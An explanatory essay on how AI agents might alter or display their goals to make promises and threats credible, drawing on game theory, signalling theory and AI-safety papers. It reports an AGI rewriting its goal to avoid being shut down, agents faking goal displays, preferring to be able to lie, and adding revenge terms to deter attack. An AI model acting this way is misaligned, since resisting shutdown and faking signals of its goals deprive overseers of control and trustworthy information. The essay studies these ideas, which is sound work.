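# How AI agents could use their own goals as credible signals in bargaining and alliances

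## Why an agent might change its goals to be trusted or feared

An AI agent is a software system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents with different goals or owners will have reasons to trade, divide resources, form alliances and sometimes threaten one another. Each has to judge whether another agent will do what it has announced. People make that judgment using contracts, courts, reputations and long acquaintance. AI agents might have one more method. If others can see an agent's goal, the agent could change it so that what it most wants is to keep a promise or carry out a threat, and show them the change.

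The theory behind this idea comes from game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and from writing on AI safety. Most of this work concerns agents that are more capable and much more consistent than any that exist.

Economists represent a goal by a *utility function*, a rule that gives higher scores to outcomes the agent values more. The standard example in AI safety is a machine whose score is the number of paperclips in the universe. A goal can also have several parts with different weights. An agent that values a partner's payoff half as much as its own has a *cooperative weight* of 0.5. An agent can also have a *punitive weight*, the value it places on harming those who attack or betray it, even when doing so reduces its own payoff.

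*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, gives the usual argument for why a goal should fit into a single scoring rule. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using time and energy and ending no better off by its own standards. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann shows more generally that others can exploit an agent in this sort of way unless it behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem is about behaviour and does not imply that the agent contains an explicit utility function.

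### The promise game

A promise or threat is *credible* when others have reason to expect the agent to carry it out. An agent can make its promise or threat credible through a commitment, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or significantly costly.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, study commitments of this kind for an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with human-level or greater ability in every area). In their simplest example, which has two steps, a person, Alice, plays either Nice or Mean. The agent wants her to play Nice and promises her a reward if she does. They give no payoffs, but these numbers fit their description.

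| What happens | Agent's payoff | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Alice plays Nice, agent keeps the reward | 10 | −2 |
| Alice plays Nice, agent pays the reward | 6 | 4 |

Once Alice has played Nice, a selfish agent will keep the reward, because doing so gives it 10 rather than 6. Alice can predict this, so she expects −2 from Nice and 0 from Mean, and she plays Mean. Both end with 0, although both would have preferred the outcome in which the agent keeps its promise. Even if the agent was sincere when it promised, it would face the same choice once Alice had played Nice. Repeating the promise more earnestly doesn't help, because the promise is *cheap talk*, a message that doesn't affect the payoffs and binds no one.

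Threats fail in the same way. Suppose the agent warns Alice that it will punish her for playing Mean. If punishing her would then use up resources and gain the agent nothing, she can ignore the warning.

Now suppose the agent's goal counts Alice. It maximises its own payoff plus *w* times hers. Paying the reward scores 6 + 4*w*, and keeping it scores 10 − 2*w*. The agent pays when

6 + 4*w* ≥ 10 − 2*w*, which means *w* ≥ 2/3.

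With a weight of 0.8, the agent values paying at 9.2 and keeping the reward at 8.4, so it pays. With a weight of 0.5, it values paying at 8 and keeping the reward at 9, so Alice would be unwise to trust it here even though it cares about her. The threshold of 2/3 is the agent's loss from paying, 4, divided by Alice's gain, 6. At exactly 2/3 the two options tie, and the agent needs a tie-break in favour of paying. A promise therefore needs less weight behind it when the agent loses little by keeping it and Alice gains a lot.

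Judged by the agent's original goal, which counts only its own payoff, the change raises the result from 0 to 6. The agent can no longer get the 10, but a selfish agent would not have got it either if Alice could read its goal.

An agent can do this by putting weight on Alice's welfare or by coming to dislike breaking its word. In the second case, a penalty of 4 or more for withholding a promised reward is enough, since it reduces the payoff from 10 to 6 or less. The two changes can lead to different behavior outside this game. An agent that puts a high weight on Alice's welfare would give her the reward even if it had promised nothing. An agent that only dislikes breaking its word would give her only what it had promised, but it would also keep promises to people it cares nothing about.

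Alice will rarely be certain that the change is real. Let *p* be the probability she puts on it. Playing Nice then gives her 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 6*p* − 2, which beats the 0 from Mean when *p* is above 1/3. This threshold is fairly low because she stands to gain 4 and lose only 2. If she stood to lose 8 from a broken promise, the threshold would be 2/3.

The first threshold concerns the agent's goal and the second concerns Alice's evidence, and it is easy to meet one without the other. An agent with a weight of 0.9 gains nothing if Alice puts the chance at 1/4, while an agent that hasn't changed its goal gets 10 if she puts it at 1/2. Both thresholds follow arithmetically from the payoffs, but that doesn't settle whether real agents would ever be in a position to use them.

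Reputation is the obvious alternative to changing goals. If the agent expects to deal with Alice again, or with people who know her, it may pay what it owes now so that it will be believed later. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (January 2020), an earlier draft of the same paper, accepts that reputation reduces the benefit of changing one's goal, but describes two limits. The immediate gain from cheating is sometimes too large for reputation to prevent it. The ability to change goals also weakens reputation, because an agent that could win back trust with a visible change of goal has less to fear from losing it.

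### Where the idea came from

Economists had the general idea first. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) cites work from 1992 onwards on commitments made by observably changing one's preferences. A familiar human example is a negotiator who says she needs a certain minimum to pay her mortgage. She is in effect describing a goal in which every result below that minimum is equally bad. If the other side believes her, they will not expect small concessions to tempt her.

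The idea first appeared in writing on AI as a way to make threats. Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that capable systems will protect their utility functions, with three exceptions. The first two are curiosities, in which a system's goal refers to its own stored form or is so bulky that deleting part of it frees useful memory. The third arises in conflicts, where an agent might add a term to its utility function that "encourages revenge even if it is costly" (quoted by Miller and colleagues) and reveal it to an opponent, who may then decide not to attack. Omohundro warns that the opponent has to believe the revelation, which brings complications of its own. In his talk, he credited this case to Carl Shulman.

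Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the point to promises. An agent might miss out on good deals because potential partners cannot trust it to deliver, so it could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal (something it values for its own sake) and let others verify that it has done so. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to commit "dual-use" because it can back extortion demands as well as honest bargains.

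Miller and colleagues then developed the idea most fully, opening with a story about a paperclip-maximising AGI whose programmers are thinking of turning it off. The AGI considers promising to look after their welfare, but sees that it would break the promise once it was safe, and that the programmers would probably see this too. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if it were turned off. When it becomes powerful enough, much later, to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

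From cases like this they draw three conditions that should cover most goal changes:

1. The agent expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. The agent cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Its utility function is at least partially observable.

They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, and that the other two are usually needed for it to hold. In the promise game, if Alice can't see the agent's goal at all and distrusts the agent, she plays Mean however the agent has changed its goal, so the change gains it nothing. If she was going to play Nice anyway, an unseen change lowers the agent's payoff by 4, because it now gives her a reward it would otherwise have kept. An agent so powerful that nobody's actions affect it has no use for Alice's trust.

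The first condition also rules out a similar-looking change, in which an agent replaces a hard goal with one that is trivially easy to satisfy, because that would be terrible by the standard of its old goal. When a machine does tamper with its own internal score, Miller and colleagues think it is more accurate to say that its goal was always a high score and people had misidentified it.

### Why the agent cannot just act as if its goal had changed

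The first condition is odd. Here U is the old utility function, U′ is the new one, and π and π′ are the best behaviours under U and U′ respectively. The condition requires π′ to do better than π *as measured by U*, but π is by definition the best behaviour under U. So why doesn't the agent keep U and simply follow π′?

According to the published paper, an agent can change its utility function U as one of its actions, and the best plan under U may include doing so. The paper gives the example of a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot unless the scan shows a different utility function. The agent can't satisfy the villain by changing only its outward behaviour.

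The same point holds in the promise game, which has no gun. The agent first changes its goal or keeps it, then Alice looks at the goal, then she plays, and only then does the agent pay the reward or keep it. Alice must decide before she can see whether the agent pays, so she relies on its goal. A selfish agent would also have trouble keeping a resolution to act as if it cared about her. By the last step Alice has already played Nice, and the agent gets 10 by keeping the reward but only 6 by paying it, so its goal gives it every reason to drop the resolution. Changing the goal removes that reason.

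This answer assumes that the agent decides afresh at each step, an assumption some theories of rational choice reject. Under functional decision theory, roughly, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in the minds of those who predict it. Such an agent could pay Alice without changing its selfish goal, provided she could predict it well enough. To predict it, she would need to inspect how it makes decisions. Miller and colleagues note that the choice of decision theory probably matters for some of their scenarios, including blackmail, but they don't pursue the point. This leaves a gap, because some possible agents may not need to change their goals.

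### Goal preservation and the orthogonality thesis

All this runs against a standard expectation that advanced AI agents will protect their goals, which Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. In an abstract on his website, Omohundro (2007) already predicted that almost all systems will protect their utility functions, but mentioned "some exceptional systems" that will want to modify them.

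The arguments for protecting a goal and for changing it both rest on what the agent's present goal recommends. They reach different conclusions because the argument for change applies when other agents respond to the goal itself. Researchers disagree about how common that situation is. Omohundro called his exceptions to goal protection "odd cases", while Miller and colleagues think that an agent facing even a few others powerful enough to matter will probably modify its goals in some way.

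The idea that an agent might change its goals to be trusted or feared has been presented as a challenge to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The challenge is to a strong version of the thesis, which holds that more or less any such pairing is possible in any given environment. A weak version requires only that, for more or less any pairing, there is some environment where it is possible. An agent far more powerful than everything around it can keep whatever goal it likes. But an agent among rivals who can read its goal will, if it is clever enough to see the advantage, move towards a goal that makes others treat it well, so some pairings of high intelligence and original goal would not last in that environment.

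The disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than the paper's title suggests. His thesis is about what is possible in principle, he allowed for "dynamical constraints" on minds that can modify themselves, and he listed social signalling among the reasons to change a goal. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their cases could equally be described as exceptions to goal preservation, but they prefer to speak of orthogonality because the decision to change depends on how intelligent the agent is. The title of the January draft named the orthogonality thesis without qualification, though the text already drew the distinction, and the word "strong" was added to the title only on publication. Häggström (2020), announcing the paper on his blog, described it as scrutiny of Omohundro's and Bostrom's theory for an AI that has to interact with other agents.

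The published abstract adds that the analysis does not weaken the arguments about the risks of AGI. That seems right, because an agent that takes on other people's welfare as a goal to win their trust has a reason to do so only for people who can help or harm it. The paper also contains no experiment, and the systems it describes do not exist.

### How far language-model agents fit

Most of today's AI agents run on large language models. Developers train a neural network on a large amount of text, then on examples and feedback, and whoever deploys it steers it with written instructions. The resulting agent may pursue a task persistently, but it contains no explicit utility function that it could show Alice. Its "goal" is a summary of how it tends to behave, given its training and instructions. It can write that it gives her payoff 0.8 times the weight of its own, but that statement is a credible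 signal only if something connects it to what the agent will do.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda (Clifton, 2020), lists credible commitment and self-modification among the things that machine intelligence may change, but cautions that some systems may make decisions using a tangle of heuristics "not easily captured in a utility function". More capable successors may not adopt a utility function either. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that calculating the expected utility of every action takes more computation than any real agent can do. It adds that an agent that started without a utility function might judge it dangerous to acquire one, since a strict maximiser sacrifices whatever its function leaves out.

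Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in versatile enough ways can in principle modify itself, for example by changing its own source code. A language-model agent with permission to edit the file that holds its instructions has a crude version of this ability. But most changes to such agents come from developers who retrain the model or operators who rewrite the instructions.

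In the promise game with a language-model agent, the original goal that matters may be the operator's, which would make the operator the one signalling. The operator asks whether an agent instructed to keep its promises will earn more than one instructed to take what it can get, and the three conditions apply to that decision much as before. Alice's calculation does not change, because it never required a utility function, only a probability above 1/3 that the agent will pay. An instruction to keep promises can have the same effect as a weight of 2/3 if Alice can see the instruction and the model reliably follows it. But the operator can restore the old instruction as soon as she has played Nice.

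## What separates an honest signal from a false one

In the promise game, Alice should play Nice only if she puts the chance that the agent will pay her above 1/3. Suppose she starts at 0.3, because about three in ten agents like this one have paid in the past. The agent then does something meant to change her mind, such as repeating its promise, spending money or displaying its goal. How far this should move her depends on how much more often honest agents do it than dishonest ones. (An honest agent here is one that will pay the reward, and a dishonest one will keep it.)

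Of every 100 agents, 30 are honest and 70 are dishonest. If 90% of the honest agents and 20% of the dishonest ones send the signal, the senders are 27 honest agents and 14 dishonest ones. When Alice sees the signal, her belief that the agent is honest should therefore rise from 0.3 to 27/41, or about 0.66, and she plays Nice. If 90% of the dishonest agents send it too, the senders are 27 honest agents and 63 dishonest ones. Her belief then stays at 0.3, so she learns nothing from the signal even though the honest agents are just as sincere as before.

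This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the two rates, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. If Alice starts from 0.3, a ratio just over 7/6 is enough to win her over. If she starts from 0.1, a ratio of 4.5 brings her exactly to 1/3, where she has no reason to prefer either move. So the same signal can win over a mildly doubtful partner and leave a suspicious one undecided.

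The rates aren't fixed, though, because dishonest agents choose whether to send the signal, and they will send any signal that benefits them. Most of the theory is about which signals they wouldn't benefit from sending.

### When words are enough

Cheap talk can be credible when the sender and receiver want the same outcome. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from driving. If a self-driving car spots debris on the road and warns the cars behind it, they can believe the warning because nobody wants a crash. In another example, a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind her. She would let them pass if she knew that none of them would take the space, but their promises are hard to believe because the driver who most wants the space has the most reason to promise not to take it.

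Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the two extreme cases. If the sender and receiver always want the same thing, there is an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither side would gain by departing from) in which messages reveal everything. If their interests are strictly opposed, neither side does better in any equilibrium than it would under *babbling*, where the messages are unrelated to the truth and the receiver ignores them.

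Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed signals between parties whose interests partly align. Their sender knows a number and, in equilibrium, reveals only which of several ranges it falls in. Suppose an agent knows what share of a budget a job needs, with every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. The client wants to fund exactly that share, and the agent wants 0.1 more. If the client believed exact figures, the agent would overstate each one by 0.1. But the agent can truthfully say whether the job needs more or less than 0.3. The client then funds 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of each range. An agent whose job needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so agents with smaller jobs prefer 0.15, those with larger jobs prefer 0.65, and none gains by lying. If the agent wanted 0.25 more than the job needs, no dividing line would keep it honest,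 and the client would learn nothing from its report.

Crawford and Sobel's (1982) theorem establishes that equilibria of this kind exist. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof and replaced it, but the theorem still holds.

In the promise game, an agent can't credibly convey a partial truth like this, because both kinds of agent want Alice to play Nice. If some sentence made her more likely to do so, both would say it, and it would no longer be evidence of which kind was speaking.

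### Costs that a dishonest sender will not pay

A costly signal can convince people when a claim alone would not. In the standard example, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), employers can use education to identify productive workers, even though it teaches the workers nothing useful, because studying is less burdensome for productive workers. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* describes a version in which two groups need different amounts of money and effort to complete each year of education.

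In an invented example, employers pay an extra 10 to anyone with enough education, and each year of study costs a productive worker 2 and an unproductive one 3. If employers require four years, only the productive worker enrols, because the study would cost that worker 8 and the unproductive one 12. If they require three years, both enrol, and employers can't use education to tell them apart. If they require six, neither enrols, because the study would cost each of them more than 10.

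A signal separates honest senders from dishonest ones when an honest sender gains more from the receiver's trust than it loses by sending the signal, while a dishonest sender loses more than it gains. For this to happen, honest and dishonest senders must differ in what they lose by sending the signal or in what they gain from being trusted.

Now suppose the agent in the promise game destroys some of its own resources in front of Alice to prove that it is serious. The cost is the same for both kinds of agent, so only a difference in gains could separate them. A dishonest agent gains 10 if Alice trusts it. An honest agent with a cooperative weight of *w* gains 6 + 4*w* by its own goal. The cost has to be above 10 to keep dishonest agents out, and an honest agent will pay that much only if

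6 + 4*w* > 10, which means *w* > 1.

Requiring a sacrifice can separate an honest agent from liars only if the honest agent cares more about Alice's payoff than about its own. An agent that gives Alice's payoff a weight of 0.8 would keep its promise, but it values her trust at only 9.2, less than a liar does. If earning her trust meant giving up 9.5, the honest agent would refuse and the liars would accept. Requiring a smaller sacrifice doesn't help, because the liars would accept that too.

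The result is worse for an agent that changed its goal to serve its original one. Alice's trust is worth only 6 by the original goal, so an agent that burns more than 10 to win it loses more than 4, however large the new weight is.

Giving the resources to Alice works better than destroying them. A dishonest agent that gives her 11 loses more than the 10 it hopes to gain. An agent with a weight of 0.8 also values what Alice receives, so by its own goal it loses only 2.2 by giving, against a gain of 9.2. The gift therefore meets the condition for separation, as a degree does. But by the original goal the agent still gives up 11 to gain 6, so the gift can identify an agent that already cared about Alice but gives a selfish agent no reason to start caring.

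Burning resources can be useful in other games. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on work by Austen-Smith and Banks on how burning money can add new equilibria to Crawford and Sobel's model. In that model, senders who know different things want different responses, so some are willing to burn more than others to get a particular response. The problem in the promise game is that the liar is willing to burn the most for any weight below 1.

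### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists study the same problem in crises between states, when a government wants a rival to believe it would fight rather than give way. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the threat. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to suggest how the United States could make its security commitments believable.

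Tying hands suits the promise game much better than sinking costs. Suppose the agent signs an enforceable contract to forfeit 5 if it withholds the reward. Cheating would gain it only 4, so it gives the reward and keeps the 5.

A selfish agent would sign this contract too, and then pay. The contract makes the two kinds of agent behave alike, which is all Alice needs, even though it doesn't help her tell them apart. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, calls this the distinction between commitment and signalling. She credits Fearon with clarifying it and applies it to how international institutions influence states.

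Fearon proves two main results about a model of such crises. First, leaders never bluff in equilibrium with either kind of signal, meaning they don't send a costly signal and then back down when a rival challenges them. Second, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. A leader who ties her hands loses nothing if no challenge comes, but if one does, she may have to fight where she would otherwise have given way. A sunk cost is lost whatever she does, so it doesn't affect that choice. A punitive weight, like a device that retaliates automatically, would tie an agent's hands in this sense and carry the same danger.

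Fearon's result ruling out bluffing depends on keeping the two mechanisms separate. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation combines them, because a state pays for the troops whatever happens and the troops also raise its chance of winning a war. In Slantchev's model, bluffing is possible in equilibrium. Fearon himself found it puzzling that his own reasoning against bluffing doesn't seem to apply in every real case.

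*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) argues that these two kinds of signal are only half of the possibilities. A sender can incur a cost now or later, and the cost can be fixed or depend on whether the sender keeps its word. The other two kinds are *instalment costs*, which are fixed and fall later, and *reducible costs*, which the sender incurs now but can offset by following through. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. When President Kennedy evacuated military families from Guantanamo during the Cuban missile crisis, he incurred a reducible cost, since the evacuation would have reduced his losses in a war. In the promise game, a reducible cost would be a deposit that the agent gets back when it pays Alice.

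To compare the four, Quek ran experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over a disputed territory, and that the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When X pays | Score at cost 0 | Score at cost 2 | Score at cost 10 |
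|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever X does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if X breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever X does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but X recovers it by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three kinds, a low cost made the threat no more believable than no cost. Quek takes this as support for Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal reveals a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised the score at both steps. Instalment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 was not statistically significant.

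These scores are opinions about an imaginary crisis, and they seem sensitive to wording. A threat with no cost is the same threat in all four experiments, yet its average score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. For every kind of cost except reducible costs, that gap is larger than the effect of raising the cost from 0 to 10, so comparisons between rows are unreliable.

In experiments that Quek published in 2016, participants played a signalling game. Senders assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to back down with or without the signal. A signal can evidently distinguish resolved senders from others and still have no effect, because receivers don't infer resolve from it.

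### Where a change of goal fits

An agent can commit itself to a promise by genuinely changing its goal. With a cooperative weight of 0.8, the agent would lose 0.8, as measured by its new goal, if it broke its promise. It incurs no penalty if Alice plays Mean, and no court or electorate has to enforce the penalty. The drawback is that Alice can't read the penalty as she could a contract, because it exists only in the agent's goal.

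The change makes the agent trustworthy, but the signal is the display of that change. If a selfish agent can produce the same display without giving anything up, the display is cheap talk and Alice should stay at 0.3, even when the change behind it is real. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where a sender loses nothing by lying, to verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold the truth but cannot lie. A display of goals could fall anywhere on this continuum, depending on how hard it is to fake.

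A change of goal may not need to be very hard to fake to be an honest signal. A selfish agent that fakes the change gains 10, minus whatever it loses by faking. If faking were its only way to win Alice's trust, that loss would have to exceed 10 to deter it. But an agent that can really change its goal would gain 6 by doing so, so a loss of more than 4 makes faking the worse choice. This assumes that the agent loses nothing by making the real change and that Alice recognises it. The loss from faking might be the work of building a convincing fake or the risk that Alice detects it. This loss deters faking where burning resources fails to, because only fakers bear it.

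A change of goal is also somewhat like an instalment cost. Judged by its original goal, the agent loses something each time its new goal leads it to do Alice a favour that it would once have skipped. Quek notes that instalments lose credibility when the sender might stop paying them, and that the sender may then need to tie its hands in some other way. Alice has the same worry here, because an agent that can change its goal once can perhaps change it back.

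### What silence reveals

Alice can also learn from agents that send no signal. If 90% of honest agents and 20% of dishonest ones signal, then 3 of the 30 honest agents stay silent, compared with 56 of the 70 dishonest ones. If Alice sees no signal, her belief that the agent is honest should fall from 0.3 to 3/59, or about 0.05.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a magic spell that compels you to tell the truth. You could cast it, at some cost, before a first date, a criminal trial or a business negotiation, and everyone would recognise it. Anyone who declined to cast it would look worse than if the spell didn't exist. Miller and colleagues expect agents to look worse in the same way if they could visibly change their goals to penalise lying but don't.

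This can hurt honest agents. Suppose Alice starts out believing there is a 0.5 probability that the other agent is honest, which is high enough for her to play Nice without a signal. Once the signal exists and agents use it at the same rates, the probability she assigns to a silent agent being honest falls to 0.11, and she plays Mean. The one honest agent in ten that can't send the signal, or never learned of it, loses a deal it would have had before.

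Economists call the extreme version of this *unravelling*. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, trace it to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. The sender's messages are verifiable, so they must contain the truth but need not be the whole truth. Suppose agents can prove their cooperative weights, and Alice trades more with an agent the higher she expects its weight to be. If they all stayed silent, she would treat each as average, so the agent with the highest weight would gain by proving it. That would lower the average among the agents still silent, and the one with the next highest weight would then gain by proving its own. This continues until only the agent with the lowest weight is silent, and Alice can infer its weight from its silence.

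The argument works only if Alice responds to every small increase in her belief that an agent is trustworthy. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows that it can break down when the receiver has only a few actions to choose from. In the promise game, Alice has two, Nice and Mean. If 40% of agents are trustworthy and all agents keep quiet, her belief is 0.4 and she plays Nice with everyone, so a trustworthy agent gains nothing by proving itself. If only 30% are trustworthy, she plays Mean with agents that keep quiet, so trustworthy agents have good reason to prove themselves.

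Miller and colleagues argue that an agent may not benefit from making itself unable to lie. In their example, an agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, and only the agent learns which. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, and one who knows it is weak destroys it. An attacker who is unsure raids the surrounding fields, which harms the agent less than losing the castle. They give no payoffs, so the agent's payoffs here are illustrative: 0 if the attacker leaves, −10 if the attacker destroys the castle and −3 if the attacker raids the fields.

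If the agent can't lie and the attacker knows this, the agent will announce a strong castle, and the attacker will take silence to mean a weak one. The agent gets 0 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −5. If the agent can lie and the attacker knows it, the attacker learns nothing from a claim to be strong, since the agent would make it either way. The attacker stays unsure and raids, and the agent gets −3, so it does better when the attacker knows it can lie.

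This depends on what the attacker wants. The attacker behaves as required if, for example, leaving is worth 0, assaulting a weak castle is worth 10 and a strong one −12, and raiding near a weak castle is worth 6 and near a strong one −1. The attacker then raids whenever the chance that the castle is weak is between 1/7 and 11/15. An attacker who did well enough from raiding would raid near a strong castle too, and the agent would gain nothing by announcing its strength.

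The result also depends on how many castles are weak. If only one in five is weak, the attacker still raids when unsure, but the truthful agent averages −2, while the one that can lie still gets −3. If one in ten is weak, the attacker doesn't raid when the agent stays silent, so the agent doesn't need to reveal that a castle is strong and can protect a weak one by saying nothing. The example also leaves out future dealings. An agent might stay silent about a strong castle today so that its silence about a weak one reveals less later.

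An agent that can choose its goals might get the −3 without being able to lie. Suppose that, before anyone learns how strong its castle is, the agent comes to value never discussing the castle's defences, and the attacker knows this. The agent's silence would then reveal nothing, and the agent could still be incapable of lying about its promises to Alice. But the attacker would have to believe that the agent would stay silent even if the castle were strong and saying so would prevent the raid.

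## Weight on a partner's welfare, compared with alliance theory

In the promise game, a weight on Alice's welfare and a weight on loyalty (keeping faith with a partner for its own sake) were each enough, but they can lead to different choices when an agent has two partners. Suppose the agent weights each partner's payoff at 0.8, and betraying one would lower that partner's payoff by 5 and raise the other's by 6. The betrayal raises the agent's score by 0.8, so it goes ahead even though it cares about both partners, whereas an agent with enough weight on loyalty would refuse.

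Miller and colleagues argue that potential allies would notice even a slight difference in loyalty. If not betraying friends makes up 50% of Bill's utility function and 51% of Cindy's, anyone choosing between them should choose Cindy, all else being equal.

This argument implies that Cindy is safer than Bill, but not by how much. Suppose a betrayal takes 10 points off the loyalty part of each goal, and the rest of each goal counts only the agent's own payoff. Bill will betray a friend for any gain above 10, and Cindy for any gain above about 10.4, so they behave differently only when the gain is between those two amounts. The same difference of one percentage point matters more at higher weights on loyalty. An agent at 90% resists gains of up to 90, and one at 91% resists up to about 101.

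The percentages also mean little without a fixed scale, because utility has no natural unit. If a betrayal took 20 points off Bill's loyalty score and 10 off Cindy's, Bill would be the safer ally at 50%. Potential allies also rarely differ only in their percentages. States sometimes sign alliances with unreliable partners, a puzzle that *International reputation and alliance portfolios* tries to explain. An agent might likewise prefer a strong ally at 50% to a weak one at 51%.

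### How large the weight has to be

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a partnership in which each side can gain by cheating. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Here each agent's score is its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's payoff.

| What happens | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 + 3*w* |
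| Agent cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 5 | 5*w* |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 + *w* |

If the partner cooperates, the agent does best to cooperate when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3. If the partner defects, the agent does best to cooperate when 5*w* ≥ 1 + *w*, or *w* ≥ 1/4. As in the promise game, each threshold is the agent's loss from cooperating divided by the partner's gain. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, and cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4.

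If the agent's weight on its partner's welfare is 2/3 or more, cooperating is best whatever the partner does, and if it is below 1/4, defecting is. Between these thresholds, the agent does best to exploit a partner who cooperates and cooperate with one who defects. With a weight of 0.5, for example, it scores 5 by exploiting a cooperator and 4.5 by cooperating. Against a defector, it scores 2.5 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, so a partner who can read this weight does best to defect.

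The next table shows what an agent earns, by its original selfish goal, when each side knows the other's weight.

| Agent's weight | Partner's weight is 0 | Partner's weight is 0.5 | Partner's weight is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 or 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

When each agent puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's welfare, there are three equilibria. In two of them, one agent exploits the other. In the third, each cooperates two-thirds of the time and earns about 2.56 on average.

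A small weight on a partner's welfare is not enough to make an agent an ally. An agent with a weight of 0.2 acts exactly like a selfish one, and an agent with a weight of 0.5 still exploits anyone who cooperates with it. A large weight makes the agent cooperate, but if the weight is unconditional, any partner with a weight below 2/3 will exploit it, earning 5 and leaving it with 0. An agent never earns more by raising its own weight, whatever its partner's weight is. Two selfish agents would each earn 3 instead of 1 if they both moved to 0.8, but neither has a reason to move first.

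The odd behaviour between the thresholds comes from these particular payoffs, so no single weight is safe in every game. If exploiting a cooperator gave a payoff of 4 instead of 5, and being exploited gave −2 instead of 0, the threshold against a cooperator would be 1/5 and the threshold against a defector would be 1. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would then cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, as a sensible ally should.

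With the original payoffs, a weight on loyalty can lead an agent to cooperate when its partner cooperates and defect when its partner defects. Suppose an agent is selfish except that it loses 3 points whenever it defects on a partner who has cooperated, and a selfish partner who knows this moves first. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting, so it cooperates and the partner earns 3. If the partner defects, the agent defects too and the partner earns 1. The partner therefore cooperates, and the agent earns 3 by its original goal, compared with 1 if it had no weight on loyalty. An agent with a weight of 0.8 on the partner's welfare would cooperate whatever the partner did, so the same partner would defect and the agent would earn 0.

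### Merged goals

Two agents can also adopt the same goal. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one agent values only paperclips and another values only thumbtacks, and both change their goals to give half the weight to each product. Each agent reduces the weight on its own product in exchange for weight in the other's goal. If they can make both changes at the same time, neither has to go first.

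The agents still have to agree on how much weight the merged goal gives each of them. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose it gives weight *a* to the first agent's payoff and 1 − *a* to the second's. Mutual cooperation scores 3 for any *a*, and the outcome in which the first agent exploits the second scores 5*a*. If *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6, mutual cooperation scores highest. If *a* is 0.7, exploitation scores 3.5. The second agent then gets 0, less than the 1 it would earn with no agreement, so it has no reason to accept the merger.

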